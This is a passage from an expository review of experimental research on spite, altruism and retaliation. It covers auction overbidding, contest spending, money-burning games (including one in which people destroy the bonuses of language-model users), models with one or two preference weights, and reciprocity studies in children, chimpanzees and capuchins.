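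Other experiments provide more support for joy of winning. *Understanding Overbidding In Second Price Auctions* (Cooper and Fang, 2008) found support for both this motive and spite. In the experiment, bidders received imprecise information about a rival's value. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was similar to their own, which suggests that they wanted to win a close contest. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was much higher, which fits spite better.

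Participants in the *Entry into auctions* experiment bid above their value more than half the time in second-price auctions and were also too willing to enter auctions. The researchers suggest that joy of winning may explain this, although someone who wants to raise a rival's price also has a reason to enter. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, propose that bidders know a higher bid can bring losses but underestimate those losses, or overestimate how much it improves their chances of winning. That could explain overbidding in general, but not why so many of Andreoni and colleagues' students stopped one token short of a rival's value.

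People also differ greatly in how they treat a likely winner. Of the 40 students in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, eight never overbid when they knew a rival valued the item more, while 11 did so more than half the time. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* describes a similar split in a bidding experiment by Erik Kimbrough and a colleague, in which most people were either as spiteful as possible or not spiteful at all. Participants were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were about 70% of the time.

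### Spending too much in contests

In a contest, such as lobbying for a licence, everyone pays but only one person wins. The simplest version is a lottery for a prize worth V. Two players buy x and y tickets at one token each, so the first player wins with probability x/(x + y). Suppose each player cares about her own expected payoff minus *s* times her rival's. The first player's utility is:

U = [V × x/(x + y) − x] − s × [V × y/(x + y) − y]

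Buying one more ticket costs her a token and raises her chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². This is worth V times the increase because she may win the prize, and another sV times the increase because her rival becomes less likely to win it. She keeps buying until the benefit of another ticket equals its cost:

(1 + s)V × y/(x + y)² = 1

If both players buy the same number of tickets, y/(x + y)² equals 1/(4x), so each spends:

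x = (1 + s)V/4

For a prize of 100 tokens, self-interested players spend 25 each, while players with s = 0.5 spend 37.5 each. Each still wins half the time, so the extra spending only reduces each player's expected profit from 25 tokens to 12.5. At s = 1, the two players together spend as much as the prize is worth.

Participants in contest experiments often spend more than self-interested players would. Herrmann and Orzen (2008) show in *The appearance of homo rivalis* that this overspending is in theory compatible with concerns about fairness, so it need not mean that participants are spiteful.

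Ada and Ben, who both split money equally in the dictator game, illustrate how this could happen. If players judge the final payoffs by Fehr and Schmidt's model, two players like Ada would each spend about 27 tokens on a prize of 100, and two like Ben would each spend about 14. Both would feel guilty about winning, but only Ada also hates ending up behind. How someone shares a windfall therefore poorly predicts how hard she will compete, even if she cares about fairness in both cases.

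Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, tested a contest in which spite and risk aversion have different effects. In their second-price all-pay auction, the higher bidder wins the prize but both bidders pay the lower bid, much as two competing firms both lose money until one leaves the market. A bidder who dislikes her rival's profit minds the cost of holding out less because her rival pays it too, and she also gains by keeping the prize from him. Spite should therefore raise bids except when the bidder values the prize highly, while risk aversion should lower bids however much the bidder values it.

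In Jena, 138 participants bid too high at low and middle values and too low at the highest values, which is the pattern expected from spite. The best-fitting *a* was 0.66. A model with risk aversion instead of spite fit the bids no better than a model of self-interested, risk-neutral bidders.

Kirchkamp and Mill also measured each person's spite separately, using a questionnaire, a task in which people could raise a losing bid to make the winner pay more, and a series of choices between payments to themselves and another person. Participants with higher combined scores overbid more in the all-pay auction. Each extra point of spite was associated with 3.7 points more overbidding, though the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.4 to 7.0.

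In a first-price auction with a separate group of 106 participants, spite scores did not predict average overbidding. More spiteful people also raised their bids less steeply as the item's value to them increased, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. So spite seems to matter in some competitive settings, but it does not explain high bids in general.

### Destroying money for no gain

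Someone who overspends in a contest may want the prize. Money-burning games rule out this explanation because players gain no money by destroying someone else's. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald used such a game in 2001. Klaus Abbink's later "joy of destruction" experiments, with Abdolkarim Sadrieh and with Benedikt Herrmann, suggest that some people destroy others' money even without an apparent reason.

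In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) used a money-burning game to study how people treat those who get help from AI. One group of participants counted emojis in five grids and could earn a £1 bonus. Only some of them could press a button to see a correct answer from a language model.

A second group of 491 people in Britain then received 40p each and could spend it on destroying bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p. They made decisions about 13 people who had all earned the full bonus, and the researchers randomly chose one of those decisions to carry out. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed.

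| Tasks done with the model's help | Use observed | Use reported by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 5 | 36% | 32% |

People who had no access to the model also lost about 10% on average, although most participants destroyed none of their money. People who said they hadn't used the model lost slightly more than those the researchers had observed not using it, perhaps because participants suspected them of lying.

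The extra destruction aimed at model users resembles punishment more than unprovoked harm, even though model users had broken no rule and taken nothing from the people who destroyed their money. Participants who destroyed more also tended to rate model users as lazier, and Niszczota and Grützner interpret the destruction as a response to undeserved earnings.

The 10% lost by people who worked without help is better evidence of unprovoked harm. But some of that loss may come from confusion, since participants answered only 75% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, or from the study's repeated invitations to destroy money.

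It is also unclear whether the participants were trying to catch up. A participant had 40p to spend and the target had a £1 bonus, so someone who compared only those amounts would feel behind. But with the fixed fees included, the participant had £2.65 and the target had £2.00. Participants may still have destroyed money to increase their lead, because each penny they spent removed five from the target.

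When harm costs more, few people choose it. In Kirchkamp and Mill's payment choices, participants could reduce another person's payoff but never raise their own by doing so. Only 18% ever reduced the other person's payoff, and 12% did so at a cost to themselves. Each point they gave up removed between 1.5 and 2.3 points from the other person, so a strong enough concern for relative payoff could explain even those choices. None of these experiments used the one-for-one price that would distinguish that concern from spite in the strict sense.

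### Giving by the same people

If one fixed number described how a person values other people's payoffs, anyone with a positive *a* would give nothing as a dictator, so the people who overbid to hurt a rival would be the same people who give nothing. Averages from separate experiments can't rule this out, because roughly a third of dictators give nothing and a similar share of Andreoni and colleagues' students overbid more than half the time when they expected to lose. Neither Andreoni and colleagues nor Niszczota and Grützner measured how much their participants would give.

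Kirchkamp and Mill measured generosity in the same participants by asking them to choose between divisions of money that gave different amounts to another person. More generous participants tended to have lower spite scores, but the correlation was only −0.16, with a 95% range from about −0.28 to −0.04.

The true correlation could be considerably stronger, because the three measures of spite were barely correlated with one another. Their combined score has an estimated reliability of about 0.12. By the formula given earlier, that would shrink a true correlation of about −0.5 to −0.16, even if the measure of giving were perfect. But the measure of giving and one of the spite measures both used choices between payments to oneself and another person, which could make giving and spite look more opposed than they are.

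Generosity also did not predict lower bids. In the all-pay auction, more generous participants bid slightly more than others with the same spite scores and attitudes to risk, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. In the first-price auction, generosity and bids were almost unrelated. These comparisons would miss any tendency for generous people to bid less because they are less spiteful, but that effect should be small, since the correlation between generosity and spite scores was −0.16.

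## Whether spite is the opposite of altruism or a separate motive

A weak negative correlation between generosity and spite, like Kirchkamp and Mill's −0.16, fits two accounts. In one, altruism and spite are opposite ends of a single scale, with most people near indifference in the middle. In the other, a person's attitude depends on whether the other person has less than she does, has more, or has wronged her, so she can be kind to some people and hostile to others.

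### One weight, from spite to altruism

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, starts from the simplest version of the single scale:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w lies between −1 and 1. It is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish person and negative for a spiteful one.

Suppose a player values each of a stranger's tokens at w times one of her own. She will pay one token to give the stranger m tokens if w is above 1/m, and she will pay one token to destroy k of the stranger's tokens if w is below −1/k. No value of w meets both conditions, so anyone who would pay to harm a stranger without provocation would never pay to help one, however many tokens the stranger would gain. The people who harm without provocation should therefore give the least.

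Even if spite were exactly the opposite of altruism, the correlation between them could be modest. If 20% of people harm others, 28% give and 52% do neither, the correlation between harming and giving (each scored as yes or no) is only −0.31. A sharper test is whether anyone does both.

A fixed weight w on the other player's payoff fits behavior in the ultimatum game poorly. Levine used 130 offers from experiments in four countries, in which players divided $10. About 65% of responders accepted when the proposer demanded around $7. This implies that the typical responder was roughly indifferent between accepting $3 and rejecting it, so 3 + 7w = 0 and w = −3/7. After allowing for the chance of rejection, a proposer with that weight would get a utility of 3.71 from demanding $7 and 3.43 from demanding $6. She should demand $7, but about half of proposers demanded around $6, so people were more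 hostile as responders than as proposers.

Levine therefore let the weight depend on the other player's character:

w = (a + λb)/(1 + λ)

Here a is the player's own altruism, b is her belief about the other player's altruism, and λ is how strongly she responds to that belief. He settled on λ = 0.45, with 20% of people at a = −0.9, 52% at −0.22 and 28% at 0.29.

This version allows retaliation, but λ is the same for everyone. The people with the lowest a still retaliate most and give least towards any given opponent, so reciprocity doesn't add a second dimension on which people differ.

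Levine acknowledges that the model predicts no giving in the dictator game, because with w below 1 a player always values a token kept more than a token given away. It also predicts that at least 20% of people would harm a stranger without provocation if the cost were low enough. He notes that players showed very little spite when they had the chance in a public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues.

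### Separate weights for being ahead and being behind

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a more flexible formula:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when she is behind, and it falls if the other player has misbehaved. Without misbehaviour, this has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's model, with ρ equal to the guilt parameter and σ equal to minus the envy parameter, except that Charness and Rabin let both weights be positive or negative.

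Ada, who shares windfalls equally and rejects low offers, has ρ = 0.6 and σ = −0.8. This table shows two choices she would make and the single weight that would explain each one.

| Ada's position | She could have | She chooses | Single weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 12 for her, 4 for the other player | 11 for her, 8 for the other player | Above 0.2 |
| Behind | 6 for her, 14 for the other player | 5 for her, 10 for the other player | Below −0.33 |

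A player pays one token to give four to a poorer player, and also pays one token to take four from a richer player. No single weight on other players' payoffs can produce both choices, because the first requires a positive weight and the second a negative one.

Kerschbamer's (2015) equality-equivalence test, described in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, is designed to identify people like Ada without assuming a particular formula. It sorts people by whether they would pay to help another person, pay to harm them or do neither, first when they are ahead of that person and then when they are behind. Three possible choices in each of two situations give nine types, which *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration* names as follows.

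| | Hostile when behind | Neutral when behind | Kind when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile when ahead** | Spiteful | Kick-down | Equality averse |
| **Neutral when ahead** | Envious | Selfish | Kiss-up |
| **Kind when ahead** | Inequality averse (Ada) | Maximin | Altruistic |

A single weight allows only the spiteful, selfish and altruistic types. If many people belong to the other six, one dimension is too few.

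*Social preferences and political attitudes* (Kerschbamer and Müller, 2020) found that a majority of a large and varied German sample were inequality averse, which is strong evidence against a single scale from spite to altruism. But the proportion varies with who takes part. In Kerschbamer's own experiment, less than a quarter of participants fitted any form of inequality aversion. *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) found inequality-averse, altruistic and selfish groups in a representative sample, but only altruistic and selfish groups among students. Much of the evidence for a single scale could therefore be a result of studying students.

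Charness and Rabin compared models of 903 decisions by second movers and dictators. Choices were predicted better by a model that weighted the other person's payoff differently depending on whether the participant was ahead or behind. Its log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model predicts better, was −527.7, compared with −574.5 for a single weight and −593.4 for pure self-interest. The best-fitting weights were 0.42 when ahead and about zero when behind. These are averages across participants, so they show that the typical person cares more about someone poorer than about someone richer, but they don't show that the two weights vary independently between people.

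Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that people who were kind when ahead were also more trustworthy in a trust game and contributed more to a public good. The experiments were spread over more than a year.

Using two weights separates generosity from hostility towards richer people, but not from every kind of spite. ρ is negative for someone who pays to harm a poorer stranger and positive for someone who pays to help him. The two-weight model, like Levine's, therefore still treats helping and harming the same innocent person, in the same position, as opposites.

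### Why evolution need not make spite the mirror of altruism

Biologists call an act spiteful if it reduces the lifetime reproduction of both the actor and the target, whatever the motive. By this definition, an animal that destroys a rival's food and later gets more for itself is selfish rather than spiteful.

W. D. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for natural selection to favour a social act:

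r × B > C

C is the cost to the actor and B is the benefit to the recipient. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. When the act does harm, B is negative, so r must be negative too, meaning that the target must be less likely than average to share the actor's genes.

Relatedness (r) is often strongly positive but rarely strongly negative. Full siblings have an r of about 0.5, so selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the actor loses. Relatedness averages zero across a whole population, including the actor, whose relatedness to itself is 1. So in a population of 101, the actor's average relatedness to the other 100 is −0.01, and selection favours harming one of them at random only if the target loses more than 100 times what the actor does. Most of the benefit of weakening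 one competitor goes to the other competitors, who share none of the actor's loss.

Spite can evolve more easily if organisms can pick out targets that don't share their genes. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) cite red fire ants, a parasitoid wasp and certain bacteria as examples of spite. Organisms can thus evolve both to help kin and to harm outsiders, and the two behaviours depend on different conditions.

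Other models produce spite without kinship. In Patrick Forber and Rory Smead's model of the ultimatum game, players meet others unlike themselves more often than they would by chance. This helps spiteful strategies, which in turn help fair ones. Patra and colleagues instead assume that some players are prejudiced and treat each other better than they treat everyone else. Once the prejudice is strong enough, spiteful players suddenly become the most common.

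In Patra and colleagues' model, "spite" means offering little and demanding a lot. That describes a stingy person who retaliates, like the Spanish participants who gave nothing and rejected every unequal offer. A player who offers a lot and demands a lot counts as fair. Offering and demanding are separate traits in the model, and selection can combine them in different ways. The model can't show how they combine in people.

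### How many people harm without provocation

One of Charness and Rabin's games tests Levine's prediction about unprovoked harm. Participants could either take 200 for themselves and give another person 800, or leave both with nothing. By Levine's estimates, the most spiteful fifth of people would put a weight of about −0.69 on a stranger's payoff, so they should give up 200 to destroy the other person's 800. None of the 36 participants did. If a fifth of people were willing to, the chance of seeing none among 36 would be about 1 in 3,000.

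Participants chose to destroy the money somewhat more often when provoked. Six of 58 did so after the other person had turned down an equal split. With so few people, the increase could be chance, but it suggests why Levine's estimate of spite was too high. He inferred spite from rejections in the ultimatum game, which are responses to a low offer.

People harm others more often when it costs them nothing. Charness and Rabin describe an experiment by Gary Charness and Brit Grosskopf in which each of 108 people received 600 and chose how much someone else would get, from 300 to 1,200. Three-quarters chose the maximum, and 8% chose less than 600. Those 8% may have wanted to have more than the other person, or may just have wanted the other person to get less.

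Stanley, Zhang and Lewis report a much higher figure in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. They had 73 undergraduates choose repeatedly between two divisions of points, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. They fitted a formula with separate weights for the person's own payoff, the other's payoff, envy and guilt. A third of choosers put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, which the researchers interpret as spite or sadism.

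| Evidence | What counts as hostile | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and Rabin | Giving up 200 to destroy a richer person's 800 | 0 of 36 |
| Kerschbamer | Choices consistent with spite | Under 7% |
| Charness and Grosskopf | Giving someone less than oneself when giving more is free | 8% |
| Stanley and colleagues | Any negative weight on the other's payoff, apart from envy and guilt | 33% |
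| Levine | Any negative weight, inferred mostly from ultimatum games | 72% (20% with a weight of about −0.9) |

A third is probably too high an estimate of how many people would harm a stranger. The average weight on the other's payoff was only 0.05, and someone who doesn't care about a stranger has a roughly even chance of getting a negative estimate. The students played for points and course credit, had eight seconds per choice, and met the same partners repeatedly, so some may have been careless and others may have been retaliating. About 11% had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues call this masochism or self-sacrifice, but it could also come from careless answers.

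A negative weight in this formula also doesn't always mean hostility. A person who is ahead feels less guilt when the other's payoff rises. Ignoring the exponents in the formula, someone with a weight of −0.10 on the other's payoff and a guilt parameter of 0.26 (the sample average) values each extra point for a poorer partner at 0.16, so she would prefer him to have more even though she would count among the spiteful third.

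Removing the separate weight on the other person's payoff made the formula fit much worse, so concern about the gap can't fully replace concern about that payoff. This supports treating spite and relative-payoff concern as different motives. Stanley and colleagues also report that altruism and envy correlated at 0.46, which would mean that more generous people mind being behind more. But when a person is behind, the formula subtracts envy from altruism, so overestimates of the two can cancel out. Such errors would produce a positive correlation by themselves.

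### Measures that assume one dimension

Psychologists often measure social value orientation, which is how a person weighs her own payoff against someone else's. In one version, the ring test, people choose between pairs of payments, and researchers use the choices to classify them as types such as altruists, individualists, competitors and aggressors. Kerschbamer points out that the ring test assumes linear preferences, which means that a person weighs the two payoffs the same way whether she is ahead or behind. The scoring method makes altruists and aggressors opposites, so the result can't count as evidence that altruism and spite lie on a single dimension.

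People can appear to fall into distinct groups even when their spite varies smoothly. The bidding experiment by Erik Kimbrough and Philipp Reiss, described earlier, found an all-or-nothing split, but harming others in it cost nothing. With a linear weight on others' payoffs, anyone whose weight was even slightly below zero would do as much harm as she could, so a smooth range of weights would produce the same split.

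Questionnaires provide the best evidence that spite and altruism are opposite ends of one dimension. David Marcus and colleagues introduced the Spitefulness Scale in 2014 and found that people with higher scores were more aggressive, less agreeable and less prone to guilt. In a 2018 study of 1,261 people, Morten Moshagen and colleagues found that spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy, and at 0.59 with sadism and with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. They attribute these correlations to a general "dark factor", a tendency to pursue one's own ends while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others.

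These correlations would be hard to explain if harming people had nothing to do with caring about them. Someone who readily admits to one bad trait on a questionnaire will probably admit to others, but the correlations are too strong for that to be the only cause.

But the questionnaires don't measure only unprovoked harm. On one item of the Spitefulness Scale, respondents rate their willingness to take a punch so that someone they dislike would get two. They may dislike that person because of something he did, in which case agreeing is closer to retaliation. Agreeableness is also a broad trait that covers both compassion and a reluctance to quarrel, so a low score could reflect a lack of either. And the dark factor groups people who merely disregard others' losses with people who want to cause them.

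### Different answers for spite and retaliation

Retaliation by generous people is much harder to explain with the single scale. Most of the Zurich cooperators, who had given up 8 tokens to provide 24 to others, also punished defectors at the one-for-one price. Under Levine's estimates, anyone who cooperated out of altruism must have an a of at least 0.58. Even with the most spiteful opponent the model allows (b = −1), a cooperator with a = 0.58 would put a weight of (0.58 − 0.45)/1.45, or about 0.09, on his payoff. Because that weight is positive, she should not punish him at any price.

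Some of those players may have cooperated because they feared punishment, which would make them less altruistic than this calculation assumes. Even then, the model can't explain why they punished others, because w never falls below −1 and so paying one token to remove one is never worthwhile. Letting λ differ between people would allow some generous people to retaliate more than others, but explaining punishment at that price would also require a stronger reaction to mistreatment than Levine's formula permits. With both changes, retaliation would become a second dimension alongside altruism.

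For unprovoked spite, by contrast, a reasonable working assumption is that spite and altruism are opposite ends of a single dimension. Paying to harm an innocent stranger is hard to combine with paying to help the same stranger, and the questionnaires suggest that people who enjoy harming others also tend to care less about them. The behavioural evidence is thin, though, because few people harm strangers at a real cost to themselves. The assumption works best when the two people are in similar positions and belong to the same group, since someone who is kind to her own group may still be spiteful towards outsiders.

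Like retaliation, hostility towards people who are merely richer can coexist with generosity, even though they need not have done anything wrong. In Kerschbamer and Müller's German sample, the most common type combined this hostility with kindness towards people who had less. A gift to a poorer stranger is therefore some evidence that the giver won't harm him for no reason, but it is a poor guide to how she will treat someone who cheats her or becomes richer than her.

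## Retaliation and generosity in children and other animals

Almost all adults can both retaliate and be generous, so studies of adults can't easily show whether either disposition could exist without the other. Studies of children and other animals sometimes can. If four-year-olds take revenge but don't return favours, whatever produces their revenge is not enough to make them return favours. If a species retaliates but never shares, retaliation does not depend on generosity.

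If two behaviours develop at different ages, they need not share a mechanism, but researchers still have to measure how they correlate in adults. Children speak years before they read, yet adults with large spoken vocabularies also tend to read well, partly because reading draws on speech. Gratitude could likewise develop later than revenge and still draw on it, or the same upbringing could strengthen both. The age difference also means little if the test for one behaviour is harder or requires the child to give up more.

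### Paying back harm and paying back help

*Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* (Chernyak, Leimgruber and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments with 330 children aged four to eight. *Grudges come naturally to kids* (Chernyak, 2019) describes the games. Each child played on a computer with four characters, supposedly other children. In the giving version, every character received a sticker and the child got none, then one character gave its sticker to the child. The child then received another sticker and had to give it to one of the four. In the stealing version, one character stole the child's sticker, and the child could later take a sticker from any of the four.

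Children of all ages gave their sticker away at random, but when they could take one, they tended to take it from the thief. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the difference, since nearly all the children remembered who had helped them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Kids Hardwired for Revenge?*, the findings also held among those who answered the memory question correctly.

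The number of stickers at stake doesn't explain whom the children chose either, because a child lost one sticker whoever she gave it to and gained one whoever she took it from. However, a child who takes a sticker from a thief may only want her property back, without caring whether the thief suffers.

When the researchers asked children whom they *should* give to, seven- and eight-year-olds picked the character who had helped them, while younger children still chose at random. Children were much more likely to return a favour if they had first heard a story about a boy who thought he should return one. This suggests that younger children can follow a rule about returning favours but don't yet know it.

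Other researchers have found gratitude at similar ages. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2017) describe young children as engaging in direct reciprocity, repaying the particular person who helped them. In *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating* (Messer, Burgess and colleagues, 2017), children worked in pairs, with an average age of just over six. Each chose whether their partner got a larger or smaller reward, without giving up anything themselves, and the partner's earlier choices influenced their own. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* (2025) reports that five-year-olds sometimes put returning a favour ahead of honesty.

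The number of partners may explain part of the disagreement. With one partner, a child who becomes kinder to everyone after being treated well looks the same as a child who is repaying a favour. Chernyak and colleagues used four characters, which let them separate the two, and concluded that children's positive reciprocity was general at first. The five-year-olds who cheated are harder to explain this way if they felt obliged to a particular person.

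Even infants seem to understand both kinds of reciprocity. In *Infants expect some degree of positive and negative reciprocity between strangers*, 15-month-olds were surprised when someone responded to bad treatment with kindness, or to kindness with bad treatment. The age difference that Chernyak and colleagues found is therefore in children's own behavior rather than in their expectations of others.

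Differences between preschoolers are another kind of evidence for separate mechanisms. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity* used a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. Only children who passed responded to a fair ultimatum offer by making a fair offer of their own as dictators. Both groups were about equally likely to reject unfair offers, and both shared less after receiving one. Repaying kindness may therefore require an understanding of other minds that retaliation does not. Passing the test could also just be a sign of general maturity, although it is then unclear why maturity would matter for only one kind of reciprocity.

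### Refusing to get less and refusing to get more

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children sat facing each other, and one decided whether they would both get the treats on offer or both get nothing. Some deciders were offered one treat for themselves and four for the other child, and the rest were offered the reverse. All deciders also received equal offers for comparison.

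In all seven societies, children gave up one treat to stop the other child from getting four. They began by the age of 4 to 6 in Canada and the United States, but only by 10 in Mexico. Children refused the larger share only in Canada, the United States and Uganda, and this began several years later than the first kind of refusal. Blake and colleagues think this supports the idea that the two kinds of refusal involve different psychological processes.

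However, a child who refuses gives up one treat to avoid being behind and four to avoid being ahead. The table uses the envy parameter (α) and guilt parameter (β) from Fehr and Schmidt's model to compare these choices with those in Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach's *Egalitarianism in young children* (2008). Each pair of payoffs lists the child's own first.

| Choice | Treats the child gives up | Parameter needed | Who made the choice |
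|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 over 1–4 | 1 | α above 0.33 | Children in all seven societies |
| 0–0 over 4–1 | 4 | β above 1.33 | Older children in three societies |
| 1–1 over 2–0 | 1 | β above 0.5 | 45% of Swiss children aged 7–8 |
| 1–1 over 1–0 | 0 | β above 0 | 78% of Swiss children aged 7–8 |
| 1–1 over 1–2 | 0 | α above 0 | 80% of Swiss children aged 7–8 |

Fehr and Schmidt excluded guilt parameters of 1 or more as implausible, because someone with so high a parameter would burn a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar. Children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal may therefore have disliked having more, but not enough to throw away four treats. Refusing the larger share isn't generous, since the other child loses a treat too. Blake and colleagues raise the possibility that children who did refuse it worried about looking unfair to the child across the table.

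Fehr and colleagues tested 229 Swiss children aged three to eight with anonymous partners. When the partner came from their own playschool or school, 8.7% of children aged 3–4 gave up a sweet to share equally, compared with 22% at 5–6 and 45% at 7–8. In the two games where children could choose equality without giving up a sweet, their choices were indistinguishable from chance until 7–8, when most chose equality in both. When neither required a sacrifice, a dislike of having more and a dislike of having less therefore appeared at about the same age.

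When the partner came from another school, children's refusal to let the partner have more did separate from their generosity. By age 5–6, most children refused to let an outsider have more than they had, even though they would have lost nothing by allowing it. But only 12% of children aged 7–8 gave up a sweet to share with an outsider.

Other tests find a concern for equality at younger ages. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, studied 120 Finnish children and found that even five-year-olds preferred throwing away a resource to keeping it. In a 2011 experiment by Katharina Hamann and colleagues, three-year-olds who unexpectedly got more than their partner gave some up to make the shares equal nearly 80% of the time if the two had worked together, and nearly 40% of the time if they hadn't. These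 findings count against the idea that children retaliate first and become generous only years later.

A child may refuse a small share partly out of frustration at getting less than they could have, and not only because of the other child. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people also refuse the smaller share, though less often, when refusing doesn't affect anyone else's payoff.

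A 2014 study by Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn gives better evidence that children care about being ahead. Five- and six-year-olds accepted less for themselves to make sure another child got even less. Fehr and colleagues classed 22% of the youngest Swiss children as "spiteful" because they chose the lowest payoff for their partner in all three games, but about 23% would have done so if the children had kept every sweet they could and chosen at random when their own payoff was the same either way.

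The Swiss data also allow a more direct test of whether generosity and concern about being behind are separate, because the same children can be compared on both. The reported percentages imply that roughly four in five of the 7–8-year-olds who shared also refused to let their partner have an extra sweet at no loss to themselves. The proportion was about the same among all children of that age, so willingness to share did not predict whether a child minded being behind. However, the comparison covers only 56 children and can't rule out a moderate link.

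### Children who punish for someone else

Children start to punish on other people's behalf early if they lose nothing by it. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, showed eight-month-olds characters on a screen and made a stone crush whichever one the infant looked at. Across five experiments with 120 infants in total, they looked more at characters that had behaved antisocially. An infant may not understand that looking causes harm. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* warns that the related preference for helpful characters may be weaker, or develop later, than researchers first thought. The same paper cites evidence that three-year-olds intervene as much when another person is wronged as when they are wronged themselves.

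Children seem to start giving something up to carry out such punishment at around six. In a 2015 experiment by Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken, six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, punished unfair divisions between two absent children more than fair ones. They punished less when they had to give something up to do it, but some still did. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a later review, also reports that laboratory studies have found costly punishment from age six, both when the children themselves lose out and when other people do.

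Costly sharing with schoolmates also becomes more common around this age. That fits the Japanese experiment, which suggested that third-party punishment is more closely associated with generosity than retaliation is. But children's self-control and understanding of rules improve over the same years, so the similar timing is weak evidence that sharing and third-party punishment are linked.

### Chimpanzees that retaliate against thieves

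In Jensen, Call and Tomasello's *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007), captive chimpanzees could pull a rope to collapse a table and send its food out of reach. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* reports that they collapsed the table about half the time when another chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away. Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* gives a rate of about 30% when they could see food but not reach it, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it.

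This comparison suggests that chimpanzees mind theft but not another animal's good fortune. In Raihani and Bshary's terms, the chimpanzees responded to a loss, as a punisher who deters cheats should, rather than to a difference in payoffs, as a competitor should. They also seem to have understood the apparatus, because they almost never collapsed the table while eating from it themselves.

Chimpanzees would not give up food to punish, however. Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *Theft in an ultimatum game*, found the same when chimpanzees and bonobos could steal from a partner's portion before the partner accepted or rejected what was left. Proposers stole consistently, but partners accepted whatever food remained. Chimpanzees clearly retaliate, but these experiments don't show that they will give up much to do so, whereas many human victims will.

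The evidence that chimpanzees lack generosity is weaker. The Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got none themselves. They were neither altruistic nor spiteful. *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities* (2008) reports that chimpanzees from two populations, when getting food for themselves, were largely indifferent to whether group members got food too.

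Chimpanzees do sometimes return favours. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes an experiment in which one chimpanzee could take guaranteed food or let her partner decide what both would get. Partners were more likely to feed a chimpanzee who had seemingly taken this risk for them. So chimpanzees are not a clear example of a species that retaliates but lacks generosity, though they seem to help mainly in response to help.

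### A lack of third-party punishment

The distinction between retaliation and third-party punishment is clearer in chimpanzees. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees the chance to stop a thief from eating stolen food. Dominant animals did this when the food had been theirs, but not when it had belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative. They evidently understood how to stop a thief, so confusion is unlikely to explain why they didn't do it for others.

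Scienceline's *Chimpanzee justice* (2012) reports a more plausible objection, that a stolen meal may be too minor an offence to provoke a bystander. Observational evidence suggests that bystanders sometimes intervene, but rarely. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* cites a study in which outsiders intervened in 14 of 175 observations. High-ranking chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques also break up fights, but this may benefit them by keeping the group stable, and it need not involve punishment. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* (2024) suggests that some form of third-party punishment may exist in rats.

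Small samples make these negative results less certain. Experiments with captive apes often include only a dozen or so animals. If one chimpanzee in ten were spiteful, a group of 12 would contain no spiteful chimpanzees 28% of the time.

### Capuchins and cleaner fish

Capuchin monkeys respond to inequality more than chimpanzees do. In a 2016 study by Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos, the monkeys could pull a rope to spill a partner's food. They did this both when the partner had stolen the food and when a person had taken it from them and given it to the partner. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (2016), they punished whether or not the partner had intended the inequality.

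In *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*, Hathaway (2016) calls monkeys spiteful for harming a partner who had more than they did. The researchers acknowledged that the monkeys may simply dislike inequality, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Spite and malice and monkeys*. Because the partner had more, concern about relative payoffs describes the behaviour better than spite.

Whether capuchins object to inequality also depends on the task. *Inequity aversion in capuchins* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2021) reports mixed evidence across studies. Monkeys were more likely to object when they had to work for their food, and when the researchers hadn't restricted their food before or after testing. In *Anything for a cheerio*, capuchins kept coordinating nearly 80% of the time even though one partner earned twice as much, perhaps because they would also have lost food by refusing.

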